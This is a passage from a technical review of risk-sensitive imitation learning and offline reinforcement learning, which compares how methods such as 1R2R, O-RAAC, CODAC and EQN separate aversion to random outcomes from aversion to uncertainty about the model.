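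RAIL reduces tail risk regardless of the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Lacotte and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead aim to train an agent that does at least as well as the demonstrator on a weighted sum of the average and CVaR. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, try to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of returns, including the good runs.

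#### The same three levers

Each method's choice among the random, unfamiliar and safe levers shows what it avoids. Suppose a person was recorded pulling the random lever, which pays 100 or 0 on a fair toss, when the unfamiliar lever was absent. Half of the reward functions in the posterior assign the unfamiliar lever a value of 100, and half assign it 0. A method with a single reward function has to assign it one value, say 50. The scores below weight the average and the worst 10% equally.

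| Criterion | Random lever | Unfamiliar lever | Safe lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROIL | 50 | 25 | 40 | Random |
| RAIL's tail penalty | 25 | 50 | 40 | Unfamiliar |

The two criteria lead to opposite choices. The table leaves out RAIL's other term, which rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator and would shift the agent's choice back towards the random lever.

Lacotte and colleagues' standard would exclude only options that score worse than the demonstrator's choice. The demonstrator pulled the random lever, which scores only 25, so the standard would allow any of the levers. An agent that matches the return distribution pulls the random lever, since no other lever pays 100 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the demonstrator had pulled the safe lever, the agent would have pulled that one too. It avoids taking on either more or less chance than the demonstrator did.

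People's attitude to risk can also depend on how a run is going. For example, they may play safe when ahead and gamble when behind. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a policy without memory cannot always reproduce such behaviour, so their agents keep track of the reward collected so far. A BROIL agent does not need this memory, because its objective depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. The two aversions can therefore also lead to policies that differ in whether they use past rewards.

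The experiments tested the idea in 50 randomly generated worlds, each with two states, two actions and five steps. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one distribution's outcomes have to shift to match the other's. With 10,000 demonstrations, the better of the two new methods came within 0.005 of the expert's distribution, while ordinary behavioural cloning stayed at 0.068 however much data it had. When the expert's actions did not depend on past rewards, ordinary cloning did slightly better. The agents knew the expert's reward function in all these tests, so aversion to ignorance about the goal could not affect their policies.

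### Asking for help in unfamiliar or dangerous states

In another type of imitation learning, a human supervisor can take over while the robot is working. Supervision takes the human's time, so the robot has to decide when to ask for it. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot hands over control if the current state is either novel or risky.

Novelty is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The robot trains an ensemble of policies on different random samples of the supervisor's actions and measures how much they disagree about what to do. For risk, it learns to predict its own success:

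risk = 1 − (estimated discounted probability of reaching the goal under the robot's current policy)

The supervisor specifies roughly how often the robot may ask for help. If that is 1% of the time, each threshold is set so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. The robot takes back control once its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its risk is below the median.

If the robot asked for help only in novel states, it would not ask in familiar ones where small errors cause failure, such as when inserting a peg into a hole. If it used only the risk estimate, it would rely on its predictions of success in states where it has no data to support them. ThriftyDAgger therefore uses the risk estimate only in states that are not novel.

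Despite its name, this risk does not measure aleatoric uncertainty. A state from which the robot is certain to fail has the maximum risk of 1, higher than a state with an even chance of success, where the outcome is far more random. The estimate also depends on the robot's skill. A poorly trained robot may fail at a task that a well-trained one always completes, so more demonstrations remove part of the risk, as they do with epistemic uncertainty. Discounting distorts the estimate further by raising the risk when success takes longer. With a discount of 1% per step, a robot certain to succeed has a risk of 0.10 if it needs 10 steps and 0.63 if it needs 100.

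Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on simulated peg insertion and on cable routing with a physical robot. The robot succeeded every time in both tasks when the supervisor was available during execution. In another experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on their own task by 58%. These results compare complete methods, so they show that asking for help at well-chosen moments is useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from detecting ignorance.

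### One safety margin for both kinds of uncertainty

More recent work on robust imitation has concentrated instead on uncertainty about how the machine will behave when conditions differ from those in the recordings. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between the expert's path and the agent's into two parts. One comes from copying the expert imperfectly, and the paper's bound on it shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The other combines errors in the model of the machine with random disturbances. Imperfect copying and model errors are both forms of ignorance, so this division does not separate ignorance from chance.

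Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, added safety to this approach. They train the policy to match the expert under the worst distribution of states within a distance ρ of the recorded path. A CVaR term then penalises the policy for coming too close to a forbidden area. For straight boundaries, the required distance from each one is

ρ / √(δ / n)

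where δ is the acceptable risk and n the number of boundaries. With two boundaries and a δ of 10%, the margin is about 4.5 times ρ. Doubling ρ doubles the margin, whether the cause is a worse model or stronger gusts of wind.

In a simulation, a drone imitated an expert that flew in a circle touching the edge of the safe area. With the standard imitation policy, the drone entered the forbidden area even without disturbances. A controller that corrected for disturbances kept the drone closer to the circle but did not keep it out of the forbidden area. With the robust and safe policy, the drone followed the expert where there was room and moved inwards near the boundaries. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan show the flight paths but give no failure rates, and they chose ρ by hand.

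The simulation applied model errors and random disturbances together, so it does not show how the drone would respond to either alone. Running them separately would not be enough to test the two aversions with this method, because training uses only the combined distance ρ. A drone with a poor model and a drone in gusty wind would learn the same policy if their values of ρ were equal.

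## Offline reinforcement learning with one kind of aversion removed

Like imitation learning, offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience, but its records also include rewards, so the agent can try to do better than whoever made the recordings. The agent cannot try anything out first, a restriction that also applied to Depeweg and colleagues' turbine and industrial agents. Other researchers have since built offline agents for a wider range of tasks, and several removed one kind of aversion to see what it contributed.

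### Why the policy leaves the data

Suppose the records show clearly that one action is worth 8. Ten other actions are each worth 5, but the agent has so little data on them that its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 9.6 on average, and the agent will prefer one of these actions to the better one 82% of the time. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but the agent acts on the highest estimate. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) points out that this draws the agent towards the actions whose values it knows least well. An offline agent learns only from existing records, so it can't discover the mistake by trying the action.

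An overestimate in one state also raises the estimates for all the states that lead to it, because agents usually estimate the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of what they would do next. Sometimes the estimates raise each other without limit, and training diverges.

Offline agents therefore need some aversion to ignorance even if their designers care only about the average result. Papers in this field often call such agents "risk-neutral", but the agents are neutral to chance and still averse to ignorance.

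### One penalty for both kinds of uncertainty

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes designed the method in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, called 1R2R, to keep an agent away from unfamiliar and noisy actions with a single risk measure. It works as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks on the records. Each predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward. Keep the five that best predict a set of held-out records.
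2. Start from a recorded state, let the current policy choose an action, and draw ten possible next states from the ensemble.
3. Rank the ten states by their estimated value and shift probability towards the worst. With CVaR over the worst half, each of the five worst gets a probability of 20% and the rest get none.
4. Draw the next state using these new probabilities and add the step to a store of simulated experience. Continue for one or five steps, then start again from another recorded state.
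5. Train the policy and its value estimates on equal parts of real and simulated experience, then repeat from step 2.

The agent trains in a simulated world where outcomes are worse than the models predict. In unfamiliar situations the networks disagree, so the ten states differ widely and the worst are very bad. The states also differ widely in noisy situations, even if the networks agree.

For normally distributed uncertainty, and a value that changes in proportion to the next state, the reweighting lowers the agent's estimate by

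K × c × √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

where σ_E and σ_A are the epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations of the next state, and K is the change in value per unit of change in that state. The constant c falls from 1.75 for CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes to 0.80 for the worst half and 0.20 for the worst 90%. On most datasets, Rigter and colleagues used the worst 90%, which discards only the best of the ten states. This is mild for a single step, but the penalty recurs at every step.

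In a one-step example, the agent picks a number as its action, and the records cover only part of the range. Without the reweighting, it picks 1, which lies outside the data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 has the highest average reward, but its outcomes vary widely. With CVaR over the worst 10%, the agent picks −0.35, avoiding 1 out of aversion to ignorance and 0.4 out of aversion to chance. An agent averse to ignorance alone would presumably have picked a number near 0.4, but the example includes only the neutral agent and the one averse to both.

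### Using a single model

Rigter and colleagues ran two ablations. In one, they kept the ensemble but skipped the reweighting, which left the agent neutral. In the other, they kept the reweighting but used only one network. With a single network, there are no differences between networks' predictions, so this agent was averse only to chance. They had no agent averse only to ignorance, so the ablations can show what aversion to ignorance adds to an agent that already avoids noise, but not what it does by itself.

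The formula suggests that the ensemble should matter most when the world has little noise. If σ_A is 12 and σ_E is 5, using a single network reduces the square root from 13 to 12. If the world has no noise, σ_A is 0 and the same change reduces the square root from 5 to 0.

The table shows the two noisy tasks with published results for both ablations. A score of 0 is the return of an untrained policy, and 100 is the return of an expert trained by trial and error. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs.

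| Agent | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to neither | 31.4 ± 4.6 | 99.7 ± 1.3 | 41.2 ± 21.9 | 56.7 ± 30.1 |
| Averse to chance (single model) | 61.3 ± 3.0 | 80.1 ± 1.9 | 47.3 ± 12.4 | 64.3 ± 17.0 |
| Averse to both (1R2R) | 64.0 ± 1.9 | 78.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 1.9 |

In Currency Exchange, the agent has 100 units of one currency and must convert them into another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and drifts towards 1.5, with random swings. Waiting earns more on average, but the rate may fall and not recover in time. The neutral agent had the highest average earnings but did very badly in its worst runs. Both averse agents avoided such bad runs but earned about a fifth less on average.

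With five runs per agent, chance could easily produce the gap between 61.3 and 64.0. The ensemble made little difference here, probably because there was little ignorance to avoid. The state consists of only the time, the rate and the amount left, and the records came from a policy that converted random amounts at random times, so one network could probably learn the task well.

The HIV Treatment task is harder to learn. The agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days, based on six measurements of the cells and viruses in a simulated patient's blood. The effect of each drug varies at random. The records came from a partly trained policy that had reached about 40% of an expert's performance.

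Here the single-model agent scored lower, but the larger difference was in the spread of its scores. One failed run out of five would account for the lower scores and roughly for their spread, and Rigter and colleagues report that some runs of one of the reduced versions became unstable. The result suggests that aversion to ignorance made training more reliable, but it does not show that removing this aversion would change the doses a successfully trained agent prescribes.

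The third case is a standard benchmark of simulated robots that move without noise. On the datasets recorded by a random policy for the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker, training diverged for both the single-model agent and the neutral one. The formula predicts this, because in a deterministic world a network that fits the data well predicts almost no noise. An agent averse only to chance therefore has almost nothing to avoid and can move into states and actions that the data doesn't cover.

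#### What else the single model removed

An ensemble also predicts better than one network, because its members' errors partly cancel, so using a single network changes the quality of the model as well as the agent's aversion. On a hopper dataset that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, the full method scored 81.6, the neutral agent with the ensemble scored 88.6, and the averse agent with one network scored 45.8. The loss of aversion cannot explain the single-network agent's low score, because the neutral agent had no aversion at all and scored higher than the full method.

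A cleaner test would keep all five networks. An agent averse only to chance could pick one network at random at each step and reweight only that network's predictions. An agent averse only to ignorance could average the value within each network, shift probability towards the networks with the lowest averages, and draw the next state without further reweighting.

#### The nearest thing to the missing agent

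RAMBO, one of the methods Rigter and colleagues used for comparison, comes close to the agent they left out. It trains its world model to make pessimistic predictions about unfamiliar actions. Rigter, who also helped develop RAMBO, classes it as a robust method, so it should be averse to ignorance and neutral to chance.

In Currency Exchange, RAMBO scored 28.7 in its worst runs and 99.6 on average, almost the same as the neutral agent. In HIV Treatment, it scored 52.5 in its worst runs and 73.3 on average, almost the same as full 1R2R. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that aversion to chance made the difference in the first task and aversion to ignorance in the second.

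But RAMBO is a different algorithm, so its scores cannot replace the results missing from the ablation. Rigter and colleagues also tried four settings for RAMBO on each task, one of which turned off its pessimism, and kept the best. If they used that setting in Currency Exchange, RAMBO was another neutral agent there.

### O-RAAC: imitation for ignorance, CVaR for chance

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause had earlier handled the two kinds of uncertainty separately in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent, O-RAAC, has one component that imitates the recorded actions and another that adjusts the imitated action by a limited amount, so the agent stays close to what it has seen. A third component estimates the whole distribution of returns, and the agent chooses its adjustments to maximise CVaR over the worst 10% of returns.

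The mechanisms are separate, so either can be removed without changing the other. O-D4PG keeps the imitation but maximises average return, so it is averse only to ignorance. RAAC keeps CVaR but drops the imitation, so it is averse only to chance. The offline comparison has no agent that is neutral to both, but it includes the one missing from the 1R2R study.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties to the standard robot tasks. At each step, the half-cheetah had a 10% chance of a large penalty if it exceeded a speed limit, and the walker and hopper had the same chance if they leaned too far. The table gives the return in the worst 10% of runs, with the average in brackets, for records of medium quality.

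| Agent | Half-cheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to both (O-RAAC) | 214 (331) | 751 (1,282) | 1,416 (1,482) |
| Averse to ignorance (O-D4PG) | 66 (341) | 31 (308) | 1,008 (1,098) |
| Averse to chance (RAAC) | −55 (−52) | 55 (92) | 71 (113) |

The effect of aversion to chance is clearest in the half-cheetah. O-RAAC and O-D4PG had almost the same average return, but O-RAAC did far better in its worst runs. It slowed to mostly below the speed limit, whereas O-D4PG kept running at speeds like those in the recorded data. Both agents were averse to ignorance, so the difference came from O-RAAC's aversion to chance.

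On the walker, O-D4PG did much worse than O-RAAC even on average. It may have trained badly on this task. Its neutrality to chance probably doesn't explain the result, because BEAR, which is also neutral to chance and stays near the data, averaged 1,318.

RAAC failed in every test. Its walker stayed up for an average of only 200 of the 500 steps. When trained on the hopper's expert records, it lasted all 500 steps but earned a reward of only 475, with almost no variation between runs, so it had probably learned to stand nearly still.

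RAAC did well when it could collect its own data, so aversion to chance was not itself the problem. Armengol Urpí and colleagues had it drive a simulated car to a target, with a 20% chance of a penalty at each step above a speed limit. RAAC stayed below the limit and arrived in 33 steps. The neutral agent arrived in 24 steps, 13 of them above the limit. It received more reward than RAAC on average (79.8 against 48.0) but much less in its worst runs (15.6 against 48.0). An agent that learns only from fixed records needs some aversion to ignorance before its aversion to chance can have the intended effect.

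### CODAC: lowering the whole distribution

Ma and colleagues built CODAC, which also learns the distribution of returns but does not imitate. It lowers the predicted returns of unfamiliar actions. In their analysis of problems with a finite number of states, the size of the reduction depends on

(policy's probability of the action − recorder's probability) / recorder's probability

If the policy picks an action half the time, this ratio is 4 when the recorder picked it 10% of the time and 0.25 when the recorder picked it 40% of the time. The ratio measures how rare an action was, not how uncertain its value is, so an action that made up 10% of a thousand records gets the same reduction as one that made up 10% of a million.

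The reduction shifts the whole distribution down by the same amount, so the average and the CVaR fall equally and the two penalties add together. In 1R2R, as in the penalty of Depeweg and colleagues, they instead combine under a square root.

CODAC-N maximises the average of the lowered distribution, while CODAC-C maximises its CVaR. Both guard against ignorance in the same way and differ only in their aversion to chance. In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal past a circle where there was a small probability of a large penalty. The records came from a neutral agent that often went through the circle. Over 100 test runs, CODAC-N spent 108 steps inside the circle and CODAC-C spent none. In a similar task with a four-legged robot, CODAC-N spent 936 steps inside and CODAC-C spent 348.

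In the task with the point, CODAC-C also had the better average (−6.1 against −8.6), although only CODAC-N was trained to maximise it. Ma and colleagues suggest that another neutral method did poorly on this task because rare large penalties may be missing from the records, which would lead an agent that considers only the average to underestimate them. With the four-legged robot, CODAC-C had a slightly worse average than CODAC-N (−456 against −433), as expected.

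Aversion to chance did not always help. On the robot tasks with random damage, CODAC-C beat CODAC-N in the worst runs on only about half the datasets. With the medium-quality walker records, CODAC-N did better both on average (1,537 against 1,121) and in the worst 10% of runs (1,159 against 902). Ma and colleagues say such results probably arise because policies with a good average on these datasets also tend to have good worst runs, and because estimates of CVaR are noisier than estimates of the mean, which can make training unstable.

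CODAC was also tested without its penalty on unfamiliar actions, but only in deterministic tasks and with an agent that was already neutral to chance. Removing the penalty lowered the hopper's score from 111.9 to 25.8 and the walker's from 111.3 to 5.9. CODAC was never run with aversion to chance alone.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) compares CODAC's penalty, which applies to the whole distribution of outcomes, with one that lowers only the average. Only the average counted in the scheduling task, so the agent had little use for a penalty on the whole distribution. CODAC's penalty did slightly worse at its best setting, with an average performance gap 1.59% larger, and became unstable at its strongest setting.

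### The three methods on the same tasks

Rigter and colleagues ran O-RAAC and CODAC on their own tasks, along with methods that are neutral to chance, including CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the records, and TD3+BC, which rewards the agent for copying recorded actions. The table gives scores for the worst 10% of runs. Random forces pushed the hopper and walker. The "mixed" records contain everything a medium policy experienced while it trained, and the "expert" records combine medium and expert behaviour.

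| Task | 1R2R | O-RAAC | CODAC | RAMBO | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency Exchange | 64.0 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 28.7 | 41.7 | 27.0 |
| HIV Treatment | 53.9 | 0.5 | 26.7 | 52.5 | 27.2 | 35.8 |
| Hopper, strong forces, mixed | 51.4 | 14.7 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 35.5 |
| Walker, strong forces, expert | 10.8 | 4.2 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

In Currency Exchange, CODAC almost certainly learned to convert everything immediately. An agent that does this gets the opening rate, which averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. It ends with an average of 100 units across all runs and about 91 across the worst tenth, which correspond to scores of 74.1 and 67.6. CODAC scored 74.0 and 67.6. 1R2R had a higher average score, 78.8, and a slightly lower CVaR, so it must have waited to convert some of the money.

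O-RAAC's score of zero means it received no foreign currency. The random policy that made the records did nothing 80% of the time, and an agent that has to stay close to those actions may learn to do nothing too. Ma and colleagues had already found that O-RAAC did poorly when the records included a lot of bad behaviour. Its mechanism against ignorance relies on familiar actions also being reasonable.

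On HIV Treatment, CODAC's average was fairly good (59.9) but its worst runs were not. Rigter and colleagues suggest that an accurate distribution of returns is hard to learn from fixed and very noisy records. If so, CODAC was trying to avoid chance but could not measure it well enough.

CQL and TD3+BC, which are neutral to chance, had the best scores by a wide margin on the walker's expert records. The scores were for the worst runs, which is the measure that 1R2R, O-RAAC and CODAC are all designed to maximise. Rigter and colleagues note that methods based on a learned model tend to do poorly on records that mix different styles of behaviour, and the two in the table, 1R2R and RAMBO, both did badly here. Having a usable policy at all seems to have mattered more in this case than the agent's attitude to chance.

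Another weakness of all these comparisons is that the experimenters chose each method's settings by testing them in the real task, which a designer with only a fixed set of records could not do. For 1R2R, they tried six combinations of simulation length and degree of caution on every dataset.

### Different ways to be averse to ignorance

Aversion to ignorance can take several forms. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared some of them in agents that were all neutral to chance. They started from SAC-N, an existing method that trains many value networks and judges each action by the lowest of their estimates. They replaced this rule with a set of plausible value vectors, each listing a value for every action, and had the agent plan for the worst vector in the set.

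The shape of the set determines how pessimistic the agent is. Suppose one network values actions X and Y at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. SAC-N corresponds to a box containing every combination of values within these ranges, including 0 for both, so a coin toss between X and Y scores 0. The convex hull contains only the two networks' value vectors and their weighted averages, so the same policy scores 5. The hull excludes the possibility that X and Y are both bad, which allows the agent to hedge with a coin toss, as in BROIL. The third shape, an ellipsoid, is centred on the average vector and large enough to cover 90% of the networks' estimates, so a few extreme networks have less influence.

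Chenreddy and Delage made nine datasets for each of four small tasks by combining three dataset sizes with three policies for collecting the data. The policies were risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse, and each took a random action 10% of the time. In a machine-replacement task with ten states of wear, the risk-seeking policy replaced the machine only in the last two states, the risk-neutral policy in the last four and the risk-averse policy in the last five.

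A recorder that is averse to chance therefore leaves few records of what happens when an old machine keeps running. A learner that is averse only to ignorance may then avoid the same gambles as the recorder, because it has few records of them.

The table gives scores averaged over the three kinds of recorder, for the smallest and largest datasets. A score of 0 corresponds to the return of a random policy, and 100 corresponds to the return of a reference policy.

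| Task and amount of data | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement, 10 records per state | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| Machine replacement, 1,000 per state | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| RiverSwim, 10 per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole, 1,000 records | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| CartPole, 100,000 records | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 records | 69 | 74 | 97 |
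| LunarLander, 100,000 records | 98 | 100 | 104 |

With little data, the ellipsoid performed best in every task, by a large margin in LunarLander. With a lot of data, the methods performed equally or almost equally, because the networks' outputs agree and all three sets shrink. The box was slightly ahead in machine replacement with a medium amount of data (97 against 95).

The recorder's attitude had a less consistent effect. Chenreddy and Delage conclude that the new sets help most when data are scarce and the recorder is risk-averse, but their detailed results support only the claim about scarce data. In RiverSwim with the least data, the ellipsoid beat the box by 29 points when the recorder was risk-seeking and by 3 when it was risk-averse. In LunarLander with the least data, the margin was between 26 and 30 points for every recorder.

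They also tested five Atari games without varying the recorder. The best version of the ellipsoid came first in two, and CQL or IQL, another established method, came first in the other three. Most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

The scores are averages over all runs, so they do not show whether any agent had fewer very bad runs. The study also did not include an agent averse to chance or an agent with no aversion. It shows that the form of aversion to ignorance matters when data are scarce, but not how an agent averse to chance would have acted on the same nine datasets.

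### Removing chance from the penalty on ignorance

An agent meant to be averse to ignorance alone needs a penalty that leaves chance out. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, showed how to calculate one. They compute the epistemic part of the variance of the return state by state, much as an agent computes values:

U(s) = γ² u(s) + γ² × (average of U over the next states)

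where γ is the discount factor and u(s) is the uncertainty that arises in state s itself. To find u(s), they take the total variance of the next state's value under the average model and subtract the part due to chance. Adding up u(s) along the way gives the exact epistemic variance, provided that the agent never returns to a state and that its beliefs about different actions are independent.

An earlier method included some of the uncertainty due to chance in its estimate of the uncertainty due to ignorance, so it gave only an upper bound. In a small example with four possible models, the bound was 21.3 and the true value was 15.7, an overestimate of 36%. The excess disappears if both the world and the policy are deterministic. In a noisy world, however, an agent that uses the bound is partly averse to chance, even if its designer wanted it to be averse only to ignorance.

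Luis and colleagues first published this result in a conference paper and then built a more general agent around it, QU-SAC. It maximises

average value + λ × √U

The agent avoids ignorance when λ is negative, which suits learning from a fixed dataset, and seeks it when λ is positive, as the planner RAZER did.

The exact calculation did not work well with neural networks because the values of u(s) were often around a thousandth, too small for a network to learn from easily. QU-SAC therefore replaces u(s) with the disagreement between several value networks, which again gives an upper bound. Each value network learns from experience simulated by a single model, so most of the effect of chance averages out before the agent compares the networks.

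Luis and colleagues report that QU-SAC did better than agents with other estimates of uncertainty, both in exploration and on fixed datasets. The datasets came from the standard robot benchmark, where the robots move without noise. A penalty that separates ignorance from chance has little advantage there, because the robots' movements involve hardly any chance.

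## Agents that use the two estimates for different decisions

Most of the agents described so far combine all penalties into a single score for each action. An agent can instead use its estimates of noise and ignorance for different decisions. For example, it can respond to noise by taking a safer route or slowing down, and to ignorance by exploring when mistakes would do little harm and stopping or handing over control otherwise.

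### The windy cliff

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind, UA-DQN. Its neural networks estimate the quantiles of the return for each action, such as the value that the return falls below 10% of the time. A wide spread between the quantiles means that the outcome varies a lot. The agent scores each action in three steps:

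1. Estimate the mean return.
2. Subtract λ times the aleatoric standard deviation.
3. Draw a random number from a normal distribution centred on the result, with a variance proportional to the epistemic variance.

The agent then takes the action with the highest draw. Draws for an unfamiliar action vary widely, so that action sometimes has the highest draw and the agent tries it. RAZER's exploration bonus has a similar purpose but raises the score of unfamiliar actions every time.

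The test world was a grid of two rows and five columns beside a cliff. The agent lost 1 point for each step and earned 10 for reaching the goal. On the ledge, wind had a 5% chance of knocking the agent off, which ended the attempt. The ledge route returned 4.8 on average, and the longer, safe route always returned 4. With λ = 0.5, an agent should therefore take the safe route if the standard deviation of the ledge route is above 1.6. That standard deviation is about 2.8 if the ledge route crosses three windy cells.

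Clements and colleagues trained four agents that differed only in how they chose actions, repeating the training 30 times for each. An ordinary agent that explored by taking random actions fell most often, because it used the ledge and sometimes stepped off by accident. The risk-neutral UA-DQN (λ = 0) also used the ledge but fell only because of the wind. Both risk-averse variants learned the safe route, so aversion to chance changed the policy.

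The two averse variants measured noise differently. The first used the variance of one network's quantiles. Clements and colleagues proved that this overestimates the noise, because on average it equals

aleatoric variance + average over quantiles of Var over networks of (quantile − that network's mean)

The second term comes from ignorance. The safe route always returns 4, so all its quantiles should be 4. Suppose a poorly trained network puts three of them at 2, 4 and 6. Their standard deviation is 1.6, so the agent subtracts 0.8 for noise that the route does not have.

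The second variant used the covariance between the quantiles of two separately trained networks. Randomness in the returns spreads both networks' quantiles in the same way and so raises the covariance, while unrelated errors cancel on average. For example, if one network's three estimates are evenly spaced and the other's are 3, 6 and 3, the covariance is zero and so is the penalty.

The first variant took longer to find the safe route and fell more often in the meantime. Its estimate made it averse to ignorance as well as chance, probably when this did the most harm, before it had learned that the safe route was safe. Luis and colleagues corrected the reverse error, in which chance inflated a penalty meant for ignorance.

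No agent was designed to be averse to ignorance alone, as was also the case in RAZER's windy bridge test. Such an agent would presumably take the risky route once trained.

Clements and colleagues also tested the epistemic estimate as a guide to exploration by running the risk-neutral version (λ = 0) on five simplified Atari games. This version did better than three related methods. Even at the end of training, 10–20% of its actions were not the ones with the highest estimated value.

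*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains an explorer to seek states where there is high epistemic uncertainty about whether a humanoid robot can recover. The explorer avoids a state only if the model predicts failure there with low uncertainty. It can still enter states where the model predicts failure with high uncertainty, which makes sense only if a fall does little damage.

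### A truck at a blind intersection

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) applied the same division to driving. In its simulation, a 12-metre truck approached an intersection where it had to give way, with its view of the crossing road partly blocked. Every second, the agent chose to stop, keep its speed or go. The reward was +10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or near miss, and future rewards were discounted by 5% per second to favour crossing quickly. The other cars did not react to the truck, which made collisions more common and differences between policies easier to measure.

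EQN combines two simpler methods, IQN and RPF. IQN uses a single network to estimate the distribution of returns, which measures chance. RPF uses an ensemble of ten networks, whose disagreement measures ignorance. It adds a second network, with fixed random weights, to each network in the ensemble. Training cancels the effect of these fixed networks where there are data, but elsewhere they keep the ensemble's estimates different.

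#### Slowing down because of chance

In sparse traffic, the neutral IQN agent drove through at full speed whenever it saw no cars. It crossed in 15.8 seconds on average and collided in 10.8% of episodes. An agent trained to maximise CVaR over the worst half of returns slowed down enough to stop if a car appeared. It took 24.0 seconds on average and collided in 0.1% of episodes. In one example where only the neutral agent crashed, both agents estimated a small probability of a collision, but the CVaR agent gave it more weight.

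The second way to respond to chance was to set a threshold on the standard deviation of the return. After ordinary training, the agent checked this value for its chosen action. If it was above the threshold, a backup policy stopped the truck if it could still stop before the intersection, and otherwise followed the agent's choice. In one case, a car slowed down behind another that was turning, and the agent expected the second car to turn too. The return from going had a standard deviation of about 3.5, so any lower threshold would have made the truck wait and prevented the collision that followed.

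The table shows results in dense traffic, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| IQN, neutral | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| IQN, CVaR over the worst 50% | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| IQN, CVaR over the worst 10% | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| IQN, noise threshold 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| IQN, noise threshold 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| IQN, noise threshold 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
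| EQN, no threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, noise threshold 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, noise threshold 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, noise threshold 1.5 and ignorance threshold 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The threshold delayed the agent less than CVaR did at the same collision rate. A designer can also adjust the threshold after training, whereas each level of CVaR requires a new training run. A neutral agent's estimates describe what happens if it keeps acting neutrally, and Hoel and colleagues use a small example to show that applying CVaR to those estimates can lead to a bad choice. But unlike CVaR, the threshold needs a sensible backup policy.

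Variance also includes differences between safe outcomes, such as crossing sooner or later. With the 5% discount, crossing after 5 seconds is worth about 7.7 and crossing after 30 seconds about 2.1. If the two are equally likely, the standard deviation is 2.8, which exceeds a threshold of 2 even though no collision is possible. This may be one reason the strictest thresholds made the truck so slow.

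#### Stopping because of ignorance

To test the response to ignorance, Hoel and colleagues raised the other cars' top speed from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to as much as 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, which removed most of the chance. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions rose sharply as the cars got faster. With a strict threshold, the backup policy took over and collisions fell to almost zero, but more episodes ran out of time. In one example, the RPF agent drove out in front of a car travelling at 23 metres per second, and the threshold prevented the crash.

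The epistemic threshold also helped in ordinary traffic. Adding it to a noise threshold of 1.5 removed the last 0.3% of collisions, with a delay of 1.7 seconds. Tightening the noise threshold to 1 also removed them, but with a delay of 23.9 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were so rare in training that the networks' estimates for them still differed. An agent that responds only to noise has to become cautious in every variable situation to avoid these few.

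Neither the epistemic threshold nor the noise threshold can replace the other. Cars hidden behind buildings are a danger that occurs in training, so the members of a well-trained ensemble should give similar estimates of the average return from driving fast, and an epistemic threshold would not stop the truck. With very fast cars, the noise estimate comes from networks that were not trained on such speeds, so a low estimate is unreliable. This is an inference, because Hoel and colleagues did not test the epistemic threshold alone in the sparse traffic or the noise threshold alone against the faster cars.

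Both thresholds trigger the same backup action, so they affect only when the truck stops. With CVaR, the responses differ more, because the truck slows throughout its approach in response to chance but stops in response to ignorance.

### Unfamiliar worlds and noisier ones

A threshold on epistemic uncertainty works only if the estimate rises in unfamiliar situations. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does, using four estimators on three small control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft.

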